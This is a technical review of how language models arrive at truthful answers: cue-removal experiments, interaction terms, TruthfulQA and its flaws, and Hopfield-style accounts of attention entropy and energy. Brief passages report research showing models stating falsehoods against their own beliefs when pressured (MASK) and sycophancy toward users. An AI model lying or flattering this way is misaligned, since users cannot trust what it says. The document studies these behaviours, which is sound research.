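# Whether truthful answers in language models come from one association or from several cues combined

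## The question, the two accounts and the terms they need

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting what comes next. If the text is "The Colosseum is in the country of", the model will very probably continue with "Italy". Researchers call this factual recall, because the prompt doesn't state the answer and the network has to rely on what it learned in training. "Spain" would fit just as well after "the country of", and "Rome" is also associated with the Colosseum. The question is why the model gives "Italy" a higher probability than either.

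Training may have left a link between the Colosseum and Italy that is strong enough to produce the answer by itself. Or the answer may come from several weaker influences added together. The word "Colosseum" may favour many Italian things, the word "country" may favour the names of countries, and "Italy" may come out ahead because it is the only candidate that both words favour. Anyone who wants to correct a false answer, or to detect one from inside the network, needs to know whether to look for one link or for a sum.

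### From the prompt to a score

A model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. The vector that represents a token at a given layer is its hidden state. A layer does not replace the hidden state with a new one. It computes two further vectors and adds them on, which Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, write in effect as:

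new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention output comes from a set of parallel attention heads, the only parts that move information from one token to another. Each head gives the current token and every earlier one an attention score, a raw measure of its relevance. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights, which sum to 1, and the head copies in a mix of information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. In the example, the answer has to appear after the last token, "of", so at least one head has to bring information about the Colosseum to that position.

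The feed-forward part, often called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one token at a time. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes the feed-forward part as both combining features already present in the hidden state and recalling facts. Recalling a fact here means that the weights turn a pattern in the input into an output vector that represents something associated with that pattern.

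After the last layer the model compares the hidden state of the final token with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a logit, the score of one candidate for the next place in the text, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The comparison is linear, apart from a normalisation step that Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, treat as a mere rescaling. The final hidden state is a sum of everything that the heads and feed-forward parts have added, so each logit is a sum as well, and so is the lead of one candidate over another:

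logit(Italy) − logit(Spain) = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

Each d is one component's contribution to the lead, and it can be negative. The last token's initial vector counts as a component. Any model of this design adds up contributions in this way, whichever account is right, so the addition is not evidence that the model integrates cues. The two accounts disagree about the sizes of the contributions.

### What counts as a true answer

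Most studies that bear on this question call an answer true if it agrees with a reference answer written beforehand. This is easy to apply to the Colosseum example but takes more care with whole sentences. The usual definition for those comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which counts a claim as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world. A claim that holds only within some belief system therefore counts as false. An answer is truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that said only "No comment" would get a perfect score. For this reason, *TruthfulQA* rates informativeness separately.

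Studies of a model's internal workings often don't have the model generate its own answers. *Energy Landscapes of Truthfulness in LLM Attention*, a 2026 workshop paper, took 300 questions, gave a small model first a true reference answer and then a false one for each, and compared the attention scores in the two cases. These are supplied answers, meaning that the experimenter chose them and the model might have produced neither. What happens inside a model when it reads a true sentence may differ from what causes it to write one.

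Truthfulness in this sense is also different from honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate the two by questioning each model with two kinds of prompt. The first is a neutral question, asked several times to find the model's "belief", meaning only the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards another. The second gives the model a reason to say something false. Accuracy is how well the belief agrees with the facts, and a lie is a statement that departs from the belief. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). So a model that has "Italy" stored may still write "Spain" under pressure, and a model that repeats a misconception it has absorbed is honest but wrong. The two accounts concern how the true answer prevails over the alternatives,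 and leave open whether the model says what it represents as true.

### TruthfulQA and the imitative falsehood

Lin and colleagues built their benchmark, TruthfulQA, from 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One question is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" The answer from GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, was that "you may develop arthritis", but the reference answer is that nothing in particular happens.

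They distinguish two reasons for a false answer. The first is that a model may not have learned enough. When asked for 1241 × 123, for example, GPT-3 gave 14812, which is too small by about a factor of ten. The second is that a false answer may be common in the training text. People often write the knuckle answer, so a model that has learned its training text well will give it a high probability. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, a false answer with high likelihood on the training distribution.

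If that is the cause, models that learn better should be less truthful, and at first they were. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. In another family, GPT-Neo/J, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. The best model overall was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human with internet access. Odd wording might have produced the same pattern, so the team changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia of the same form. The larger models did better on those versions, as they do on most tasks. Paraphrasing the original questions hardly changed the scores. The team concedes that it could not rule out more semantic weaknesses.

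These items help in choosing between the two accounts because the strongest learned association may well be the false one. In the Colosseum example, the strongest association is true, so a model that always follows it will appear well informed. In the knuckles example, the same model will output "arthritis". When a model nevertheless gives the true answer, either training has made some true association even stronger, or other cues have together outweighed the false one.

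A related failure occurs with ordinary facts. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied prompts that set several conditions at once and found that a popular condition can override a rarer one. False answers became more frequent as the imbalance in popularity grew and as the description of the dominant condition got longer. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) explains the mechanism using two groups of statements that share some words and differ in others. If the words that distinguish the rarer group lose their effect, the shared words lead the model to give the popular group's answer. In that case, the prompt contains the cue the model needs, but the cue has too little effect on the answer.

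In TruthfulQA's original results, larger models scored worse. Ren and colleagues note that this trend has reversed and models now score better with scale. In January 2025 the benchmark's team reported the same even for base models, which have had no further training after learning to predict text. In their post, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, they write that the strongest model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is probably close to human level.

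A flaw in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA prompted the post. That version paired one true answer with several false ones, many of them paraphrases of each other. According to TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on it without seeing the questions. The team replaced it with a choice between one true and one false answer, but this has not fully fixed the problem. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, still call TruthfulQA the de facto benchmark in its field, but they trained a classifier on six surface features of the new answers, such as length, hedging words and the number of negations, and it told true from false with 68.9% accuracy, also without seeing the questions. The number of negations was the most useful feature, and without it accuracy fell to 62.5%. This is partly to be expected, since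 the right reply to a misconception is often "no".

The flaw matters most for supplied answers. If true and false reference sentences differ in style, a measure taken inside the model can separate them without detecting whether they are true. A common score for such measures is the AUROC, the chance that the measure ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The six features reach 0.715 on the full set but only 0.528 on a pruned set of 476 pairs published by Namjoo and colleagues. Work done before September 2026 could not use the pruned set.

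Test questions can also end up in training data, which is called contamination. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems (2026)* cites evidence of this for TruthfulQA. A model that has memorised a question may give the true answer through one strong association with the benchmark's text, and that answer would be weak evidence of how the model handles misconceptions in general.

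### The two accounts

An association is a learned link through which a pattern in the input raises the score of a particular output. A cue is any part of the input or of what the model has stored that raises or lowers the score of a candidate answer.

According to the single-association account, a true answer ranks above its rivals because one association dominates. Other contributions are small or cancel out, and the answer would still rank first without them. In the account's strongest form, a combination of words can trigger the association. For example, a link from "Colosseum" and "country" together to "Italy" is one association, provided that the model responds to the pair as a unit. Evidence that several words in a prompt matter therefore does not count against the account.

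Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, come close to this view, though their subject is false answers. They look at subsequences, sets of tokens that occur in the prompt in a given order but not necessarily next to each other. The strength of an association, written Ψ, is the logarithm of how many times more probable an output becomes when a certain subsequence is in the input. If the subsequences act independently, then

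log P(output given the prompt) = log P(output) + the sum of Ψ over all subsequences of the prompt

This is a sum, so it is compatible with the integration account as it stands. But Sun and colleagues argue that most of its terms are negligible and that hallucination often arises when a single trigger dominates, so it is enough to compare the strongest association of the false answer with the strongest of the true one. Their example is a prompt about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". The model Olmo-7B completed the name as Elton John, and a sentence about never having watched *The Lion King* (he wrote songs for the film) made that answer more likely. Their proof of the equation assumes independence, which is a strong assumption for subsequences that share words. They offer its application to hallucination as an intuitive perspective, not as a proof. Extending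 it to true answers requires the further assumption that they also win through a single dominant association.

In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) give a more recent, related account. They describe each stored fact as a basin in the space of hidden states. Recall succeeds when the hidden state settles in the right basin, and when a model is asked about something it never learned, the state drifts outside all of them. This is close to the single-association account because each answer has one basin, but text in the prompt can pull the state away from the right basin, and the result depends on the relative strength of the pulls. Most of their evidence comes from an artificial task in which they taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, five-digit codes for 1,600 invented entities. These codes have no misconceptions attached to them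 and no related facts that could help the model recall them, so the task may favour clean recall of one item.

On the integration account, a true answer beats its rivals because several contributions, each insufficient alone, add up. Its clearest advocates are Chughtai and colleagues, who introduced the Colosseum prompt. They call a model's output additive when it meets three conditions. Several components must each raise the logit of the correct answer directly and independently. These components must differ in kind, meaning they favour different sets of outputs, so two copies of the same component do not count. Their effects must also reinforce each other on the correct answer, even if some components alone would rank another answer first.

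They illustrate this with a network that has to decide whether a number is divisible by six. The network could memorise the multiples of six. Or it could combine two tests, neither of which can identify multiples of six alone. It would give a number one point for being even and one point for being divisible by three, then answer "yes" if the total is more than 1.5. Twelve gets two points and passes, while nine gets one and fails.

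The Colosseum example works in a similar way on this view. "Colosseum" favours both "Italy" and "Rome", so it doesn't separate them, and "country" likewise doesn't separate "Italy" from "Spain". An answer has to score higher than every alternative, and different cues may rule out different alternatives. Chughtai and colleagues conclude, mostly from work on one model, Pythia-2.8b, that models recall facts primarily in this additive manner. They speculate that this is because a network can collect evidence from several shallow circuits more easily than it can build one deep one. Their three conditions are slightly weaker than the integration account, because a model could meet all of them and still contain one component that was enough by itself. In their conclusion they go further and call each mechanism insufficient alone, though elsewhere in the paper they say this only of most of the mechanisms.

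### The levels at which cues combine

"One" and "several" mean little until it is clear what is being counted. The studies count at four different levels.

| Level | One association decides if … | Cues combine if … |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens within one head | what the head copies from a single token settles the answer | the head copies from "Colosseum" and from "country", and neither part would do alone |
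| Heads | one head puts "Italy" ahead of every rival | several heads each add a little, and only their total is enough |
| Layers | one layer supplies the fact | several layers each supply part of it |
| Links learned from training data | one trigger accounts for nearly all of the rise in probability | many triggers with modest values of Ψ add up |

Attention measures such as entropy, energy and margin, taken for a single head, describe only the first of these levels. The answer may depend on twenty heads even if one of them puts all its weight on "Colosseum", or it may depend on a single head that divides its weight between two tokens. Chughtai and colleagues found individual heads that draw separate contributions from the subject and from the relation.

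Several layers can each be necessary for an answer without supplying separate cues that the model combines. Hochman and colleagues searched two models of 8 billion parameters, LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen3, for minimal sets of layers. A set is minimal if the model still answers correctly when the name in the prompt passes through those layers alone, and if no layer can be dropped. Most facts needed more than one layer, and the layers were often not neighbours, which rules out a simple picture in which a fact sits in one layer. But each layer in a set works on the output of the one before, so a single association could take four steps to carry out. For most of the facts, they also found a second, longer set of layers that would produce the right answer if they forced the model to use it. Neither account describes this redundancy well, since each set is sufficient without the other.

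For these reasons, both accounts can be right about the same answer. Suppose training has left one dominant link from the Colosseum to Italy, carried by weights in five layers and a dozen heads, none of which could produce "Italy" alone. Someone who traced the answer to its training data would report a single association, while someone who switched off heads one by one would report integration. The reverse is also possible. One head may supply the whole margin by which "Italy" wins, drawing half of it from "Colosseum" and half from "country".

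## What removing cues would show under each account

A test of the two accounts must first specify the level it examines, because an answer can depend on one thing at one level and several at another. The prompt is the easiest level to work with. For example, "The Colosseum is in the country of" contains two cues, the subject ("Colosseum") and the relation ("country of"). An experimenter can give the model both cues, only the subject, only the relation, or neither.

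In each condition, the experimenter records the log-odds of the true answer against the most probable wrong answer. If these are "Italy" and "Spain", the log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits. A positive value means the model gives "Italy" the higher probability.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, remove a cue by replacing a word's initial vector with a baseline vector that stands for no information. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) instead leaves the words in place and blocks the last token's attention to them. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Alhambra" would not count as removing a cue, because it adds a cue for Spain.

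### Four patterns

The numbers in this table are illustrative. They assume that the same rival stays strongest in all four conditions.

| Pattern | Both cues | Subject only | Relation only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single association from the subject | +2 | +2 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Addition | +2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −3 | 0 |
| Backups | +2 | +2 | +2 | −3 | −5 |
| Both required | +2 | −3 | −3 | −3 | +5 |

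In the single-association pattern, the answer depends only on the subject, not on the relation. In the addition pattern, each cue adds 2.5 points, so it takes both to overcome a deficit of 3. With backups, either cue is enough. When both are required, neither has any effect without the other.

The last column shows whether the effect of one cue depends on the presence of the other:

interaction = both − subject only − relation only + neither

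In the addition pattern, the relation adds 2.5 points whether or not the subject is present, so the interaction is zero. When the cues back each other up, the relation adds 5 points without the subject and nothing with it, so the interaction is −5. When both cues are required, the relation adds nothing without the subject and 5 points with it, so the interaction is +5.

The interaction is zero for both a single association and addition, so it cannot distinguish the two accounts by itself. The two columns with one cue can. Recording only which answer comes first is also not enough, because the model is right with both cues and wrong otherwise, whether the cues add or are both required. The network from Chughtai and colleagues that tests for divisibility by six has the same problem. If it adds up its two tests, its margins are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, but a network that had memorised the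 multiples of six would give the same yes-or-no answers.

### Backups and single removals

Many experiments remove one thing at a time. If either of two cues is enough to produce a truthful answer, removing only one has no effect, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that neither cue matters. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this error to a common definition of a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. When two causes are present and each is sufficient, neither meets that definition. A model may also compensate for a removal through parts that were less active before.

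It helps to test both removing cues from the full prompt and adding them to an empty one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of gate among a model's internal connections: AND (both cues required), OR (one cue backs up the other) and ADDER (the cues' effects add). Spoiling connections in a normal run can recover complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, while repairing connections in a spoiled run can recover complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates. The backup pattern in the table shows why the direction matters, since removing one cue from the full prompt loses no points but adding one to the empty prompt gains all 5.

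Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, an early model, using sentences in which it has to name the person who receives something. For ADDER gates, removing two connections changed the output much more than removing one. For AND gates, removing one connection had about the same effect as removing two, and for OR gates, removing one did little. The method partly determined these results, because the researchers had already sorted the connections by their response to such changes. They also found that ADDER gates contributed most to the output, which favours integration among the model's parts, though the task involves no stored facts. The number of gates they found of each kind depended on the search method.

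*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives a larger-scale example of compensation, among heads that help a model continue a random block of tokens when the block appears a second time. In GPT-2-large, removing the five clearest such heads destroyed only 3.6% of the benefit of repetition, while removing the whole group of 184 heads around them destroyed all of it. But the larger removal also cut the model's typical probability for the next token of ordinary text by a factor of more than 100. A joint removal that does this much general damage is a poor stand-in for the "neither" condition.

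### When both cues are necessary

A single association can produce the both-required pattern, which looks like integration, if its trigger is the pair of words. In the equation that Sun and colleagues use, "Colosseum" and "country" each have a strength Ψ, and so does the subsequence made of both. Removing either word also removes the pair. If the equation's independence assumption holds and the two answers have equal base rates, the interaction is the pair's Ψ for the true answer minus its Ψ for the rival. An interaction of +5, with no effect from either word alone, would then come from one association with a compound key, meaning a trigger made of several parts.

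A network that adds cues together can also produce an all-or-nothing change in the logits. Suppose each cue adds 1 point to the input of one feed-forward unit, and the unit adds 5 points to Italy's logit lead only if its input exceeds 1.5. The unit sums the cues, as in the integration account, but it adds either 5 points to the lead or none.

Changing a cue can sometimes be more informative than removing it. An association that depends on the subject and relation together should stop contributing when either one changes. Chughtai and colleagues found attention heads that don't follow this pattern. When a prompt is about Michael Jordan's country, a head that attends to the subject still raises the score of "basketball", so it responds to the subject regardless of the relation.

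*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) examined the layer at which each cue begins to determine the output, in four models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. Agarwal took the last token's hidden state from one prompt and put it into another at the same layer. In one test, the receiving prompt asked for the capital of France and the donor prompt asked for the language of Japan. Swapping the state in the middle layers mostly produced "French", which combines the donor's relation with the receiver's country, while swapping it in late layers mostly produced "Japanese". Across the models, the relation at the last token began to determine the output 10 to 16 layers before the country did. This is evidence against the model looking up the relation and country as a single unit from the start. It could still look up the pair later, once both cues have reached the last token, so the result doesn't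 settle which account is right.

The experiment also shows that removing a cue in the wrong place can mislead. In early layers, transplanting the hidden state of the country's own token changed the answer in 90 to 100% of cases, but transplanting the last token's hidden state changed it in only about 2.4%. Someone who looked only at the last token in those layers might conclude that the country was irrelevant.

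Papers also use the words "synergy" and "redundancy" in different ways. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which covers medical language models, removes attention heads and selected feed-forward neurons separately and then together. It defines synergy as the joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages, which has the opposite sign to the interaction here. In one model, AlphaMed-8B, the joint damage was about 24% less than the sum, and the paper calls this redundancy. But if the two parts were pure backups for each other, removing either one alone would do no damage and removing both would do a great deal, so the joint damage would exceed the sum. A shortfall is consistent with parts that depend on each other, because the second removal cannot break what the first has already broken. The other models showed only small interactions, which the paper does not interpret because it has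 no replication.

### Scale, rivals and averages

Contributions that add up in logits need not add up in probabilities. If "Italy" and one rival were the only candidates, the addition pattern would give "Italy" a probability of 88% with both cues, 38% with either one alone and 5% with neither. The relation would then add 33 percentage points without the subject and 50 with it, so the cues would seem to reinforce each other. If all four log-odds were higher by 2, each cue would still contribute the same amount in logits, but the relation would add 55 percentage points without the subject and only 16 with it, so the cues would seem to be partial backups for each other.

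In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) switched off many combinations of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history. Interactions between heads, particularly heads in the same layer, made up a larger share of the effect in the deeper layers. But accuracy depends only on whether the right option scores highest, so heads whose effects on the logits simply add up can appear to interact. This explanation is plausible for at least part of the result, because heads in the same layer work in parallel and cannot use each other's output.

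The choice of rival answer matters just as much. Suppose "Colosseum" adds 3 points to both "Italy" and "Rome", and "country" adds 3 points to both "Italy" and "Spain". Against "Spain", "Italy" leads by 3 whenever the subject is present, so the relation seems irrelevant. Against "Rome", it leads by 3 whenever the relation is present, so the subject seems irrelevant. If the experimenter uses the strongest rival in each condition, "Italy" leads by 3 when both cues are present and ties otherwise. The interaction is then +3, even though each logit is just the sum of the cues' contributions. Computing the four numbers separately for each serious rival avoids this problem. Chughtai and colleagues similarly criticize earlier work that compared only two names, "Mary" and "John". That comparison can explain why the model picks one name over the other, but not why it gives a name at all.

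Averages over prompts can also mislead. If the subject alone decides half of the answers and the relation alone decides the other half, the averages are +2, −0.5, −0.5 and −3. Addition would give the same averages, although no answer here involved a sum. Such mixtures do seem to occur. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier work had treated as cases of recall. They judged that 510 of them probably relied on shortcuts. A model may use only the form of the subject, guessing that someone with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. Or it may use only the relation, giving a place that often follows "was born in", whoever the person is. The four numbers are therefore needed for each prompt, not just as averages.

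### More than two cues

The interaction term extends to any number of words. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general form for a set of words S:

interaction of S = the sum, over every subset T of S, of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × the score with only T present

Here |S| and |T| are the numbers of words in the two sets. For two words, the formula reduces to the one above. Ten words require 1,024 masked versions of the prompt, so methods for long inputs test a sample of them and assume that most interactions are negligible. *SPEX* (2025) does this for inputs of about 1,000 words or other units. It reconstructs a model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each unit separately, so separate scores leave out some of what affects the output.

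Lou and colleagues typically find 50 to 150 interactions in a prompt. In one example, "strong" and "spatial" together raise the score of "variation" by 0.87 beyond what either does alone. Other interactions lower the score of the word being predicted. The pure patterns in the table are therefore unlikely to be common. However, the prompts came from financial and encyclopaedic text, not from factual questions, and one interaction could still outweigh the many others.

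### What would count against each account

The addition pattern is the clearest evidence against the single-association account, but it has to appear in individual prompts, with the rival answer held fixed. If neither cue alone keeps the true answer ahead, and the interaction between the cues is close to zero, then no single cue dominates and there is no sign of a compound key.

The integration account fails for a given answer if one cue alone keeps that answer ahead of every serious rival and removing that cue lets a rival win. Some results will be less clear, such as a lead of +2 with both cues and +0.5 with the subject alone. This counts as a single association on the definition given earlier because the subject is sufficient, even though adding the relation accounts for three quarters of the final lead.

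If either of two cues can produce the truthful answer without the other, that counts against both accounts, because neither cue dominates and neither is too weak to work alone. If the answer requires both cues, their contributions to the logits do not simply add, but this refutes neither account until an experiment inside the model shows whether the pair acts as a unit.

These comparisons require fairly precise measurement. The interaction combines four numbers, so if each has an independent error of the same size, the interaction's error is twice as large as the error in any one of them.

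### Why a correlation is weaker evidence

A study may find that some internal measure, such as attention entropy, differs between correct and incorrect answers. Such a study uses only complete prompts, so it covers only the first column of numbers in the table, where all four patterns have the same lead of +2. The measure and correctness may also share a cause. For instance, familiar facts might produce both narrower attention and more correct answers, in which case narrowing attention would not make an answer correct.

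Some rankings based on internal measures predict the effects of interventions. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks attention heads by how synergistic or redundant they are. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter harmed performance much more than adding it to random heads.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) examines a model of gene activity, not of language. The attention of some heads matched known links between genes better than that of others, but the best-matching heads mattered less to the model's predictions than random ones. Even removing 20 random heads lowered the score only slightly, from about 0.704 to 0.697.

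*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. Switching off two heads that were expected to serve particular kinds of sycophancy had almost no effect. Another head in the same layer did matter, but only ablation revealed this. Switching off one head at a time cannot rule out that a backup takes over, so the first two heads might still matter when several heads are removed together.

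## Attention as retrieval from memory, and what energy, margin and entropy measure

Studies that compare a model's attention on correct and incorrect answers often use entropy, energy and margin. Entropy measures how evenly an attention head spreads its attention across tokens. Energy and margin come from a theory that treats a head as a memory, which takes in a query and can return either one stored item or a blend of several. The theory is therefore relevant to whether truthful answers come from one association or from several cues combined.

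### The modern Hopfield network

A Hopfield network is a neural network that stores patterns and restores them from partial or damaged versions. John Hopfield described the first one in 1982. An energy function assigns a number to every state of the network, and updates lower that number until the network settles at a local minimum. If the stored patterns lie at these minima, the network retrieves a pattern by settling. In the original design, each unit has only two possible values, and the network can store only about 0.138 random patterns per unit.

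Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, introduced a version with continuous values, whose capacity for random patterns grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It has N stored patterns, x₁ to x_N, and a current state q, the query. The dot product xᵢ·q measures how well the query matches a pattern, and a positive number β sets how strongly the network favours the best match. The energy is

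E(q) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·q) + ½|q|² + (1/β) log N + ½M²

where M is the length of the longest stored pattern. The first term falls as the query matches the stored patterns better. Since a longer query could push this term down without limit, the second term penalises length. The last two terms are constants that keep the energy from going below zero.

To find the update, take the gradient of the energy with respect to the query. The second term contributes q itself. The first contributes minus an average of the stored patterns, weighted by a softmax of their matches. The gradient is therefore the query minus this average, and Alswaidan and Varner (2026), in *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy*, describe the update as one full step against it:

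new q = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(β xᵢ·q) / Σⱼ exp(β xⱼ·q)

Unlike full gradient steps in general, this one cannot overshoot. The first term of the energy is concave, so its tangent at the current query lies on or above it everywhere. Replacing the term with this tangent gives a bowl-shaped function that equals the energy at the current query and is never below the energy elsewhere. The lowest point of the bowl is the weighted average, so moving there cannot raise the energy.

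Like attention, this update takes dot products, applies a softmax to them, and uses the results as weights in an average. In a transformer, learned matrices turn the current token's hidden state into a query and the hidden states of the available tokens into keys, which serve as the stored patterns. If β is 1/√d, where d is the dimension of these vectors, then β xᵢ·q is the attention score and wᵢ is the attention weight. The memory is therefore the prompt. An attention head may retrieve the token "Colosseum" from it, but the link from the Colosseum to Italy is stored in the model's weights.

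### One pattern, several or all

Suppose a network stores two patterns, A = (3, 0) and B = (0, 3), and starts from the query (2, 1). With β = 1, the weights on A and B are 0.95 and 0.05. One update moves the query to (2.86, 0.14) and lowers the energy from 1.64 to 0.71. The next update almost reaches A. With β = 0.1, the same query gives weights of 0.57 and 0.43, and repeated updates lead to (1.5, 1.5), the average of the two patterns. If two near-duplicates, (3, 0.3) and (3, −0.3), replace A and β = 1, the query settles close to (3, 0), the midpoint between them.

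Ramsauer and colleagues call a resting point that averages over a subset of the patterns a metastable state. Which outcome occurs depends on β and on the separation of the patterns, which is how much better a pattern matches itself than it matches its nearest neighbour. The separation is 9 for A but only 0.18 for each of the near-duplicates. If a query starts close enough to a pattern, the bound on the retrieval error shrinks exponentially as the separation grows, so one update is often enough.

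When a head retrieves one pattern, it copies almost entirely from one token, which corresponds to the single-association account at the level of tokens within that head. A metastable state resembles the integration account because the head combines several tokens. A head that averages over all tokens selects no cue.

The second match is loose because the patterns that share a metastable state are similar to one another, so they may all express the same cue. If the tokenizer splits "Colosseum" into three tokens with similar keys, a head that attends equally to all three averages over several patterns but uses only one cue. "Colosseum" and "country" are different cues, and their keys may well be far apart.

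A head can still combine dissimilar cues, whose keys are far apart, without any metastable state, because it makes only one update. In the example with A and B at β = 1, the query (1.6, 1.4) gives weights of 0.65 and 0.35, so the first update produces a mixture. With two more updates, the network would almost reach A.

### What the heads of BERT do

Ramsauer and colleagues applied this scheme to BERT, a language model that reads a whole text at once instead of predicting it from left to right. For each head, they found the smallest number of tokens whose attention weights add up to 0.90, and took the median over many texts. They then sorted the heads into four classes by this median, with borders at 1/32, 1/8 and 1/2 of the text length (16, 64 and 256 tokens for a text of 512).

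Most heads averaged over a subset of tokens. Heads that averaged over more than half of the text were common in the lower layers, and the middle layers contained many of the heads that averaged over the fewest tokens. The last layers consisted mostly of heads that averaged over a medium number of tokens, between 1/32 and 1/8 of the text. Ramsauer and colleagues hypothesize that these heads collect the information the task requires, but they did not test this by ablation.

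They also followed a smaller BERT through its training. Many heads in the middle layers switched to the narrowest class after about 9,000 to 10,000 steps, just as the model's error dropped markedly, and hardly changed afterwards. It remained unclear whether the switch caused the improvement.

Such averaging doesn't clearly favour integration, because the narrowest class includes every head that needs 16 tokens or fewer. A head that puts 94% of its weight on one token falls into the same class as a head that divides its weight among four, although distinguishing one association from several combined cues would require separating them. The heads were also processing ordinary text, so the counts don't show which heads mattered for any particular answer.

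The pattern across layers also differs between models. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) used entropy to show that some of BERT's lower heads attend very broadly, typically giving no word more than 10% of the weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that the first layer of GPT-2, which unlike BERT predicts from left to right, concentrates on few tokens. Most of the models in research on truthful answers also predict from left to right, so BERT is a poor guide to their early layers.

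### The measures, worked on ten tokens

From here on, s₁ to s_N are a head's attention scores, which already include β. The energy measure in most of what follows keeps only the part of the Hopfield energy that depends on the scores:

energy = −log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

The attention entropy is H = −Σᵢ wᵢ log wᵢ. It is zero if one token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, log N, if all N tokens have equal weight. With natural logarithms, H is in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. The exponential of H, called the effective number of tokens, is easier to picture because it is the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy.

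The 2-Rényi entropy, −log Σᵢ wᵢ², also measures spread, but it is less sensitive than H to a long tail of tokens with tiny weights. Some work instead reports 1 − Σᵢ wᵢ², the chance that two tokens drawn at random according to the weights are different.

The retrieval margin is the highest score minus the second highest. It differs from the separation in the Hopfield theory, which compares stored patterns with each other and does not use the query.

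Energy and entropy are related by a short identity. The definition of the weights gives log wᵢ = sᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Rearranged, this is

log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) = sᵢ − log wᵢ

for every token i. Since the left side is the same for all tokens, averaging the right side with the attention weights leaves it unchanged:

log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ + H

The first term on the right is the mean attended score, which is the average of the tokens' scores weighted by attention. So the energy is the negative of the sum of the mean attended score and the entropy. Ramsauer and colleagues state the more general result that, of all ways to distribute the weights, softmax maximizes this sum.

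Low energy can therefore come from one strong match or from several moderate ones. The table gives four made-up sets of scores for ten tokens.

| Scores | Energy | Mean attended score | Entropy | Effective number of tokens | 1 − Σwᵢ² | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 5, nine of 0 | −5.06 | 4.71 | 0.34 | 1.4 | 0.11 | 5 |
| Four of 3.63, six of 0 | −5.06 | 3.49 | 1.56 | 4.8 | 0.77 | 0 |
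| Four of 5, six of 0 | −6.40 | 4.95 | 1.45 | 4.2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Ten of 2.76 | −5.06 | 2.76 | 2.30 | 10 | 0.90 | 0 |

In the first row, one token has a weight of 0.943. Its square is 0.889 and the other nine squares are negligible, so subtracting their sum from 1 leaves 0.11. In the second row, four tokens have a weight of 0.240 each, so their squares add up to 0.231 and leave 0.77. The heads in the first, second and last rows all have the same energy, although the first copies from one token, the second copies from four, and the last does not distinguish between the tokens.

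In the third row, three more tokens match equally well, each with a score of 5, and the energy is 1.34 lower than in the first row. Low energy is thus evidence that something in the prompt matches the query, but it doesn't show how many tokens do. The number of tokens, N, has a limited effect, because energy always lies between minus the highest score and that value minus log N. This range is 2.30 for ten tokens and 6.91 for a thousand.

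Energy can also change without changing the head's output. If every score rises by 2, the energy falls by 2, but the weights, entropy, margin and output stay the same. A difference in energy between true and false answers could come entirely from such a shift. That difference might still help to detect false answers, but it would not explain how the head contributes to the true one.

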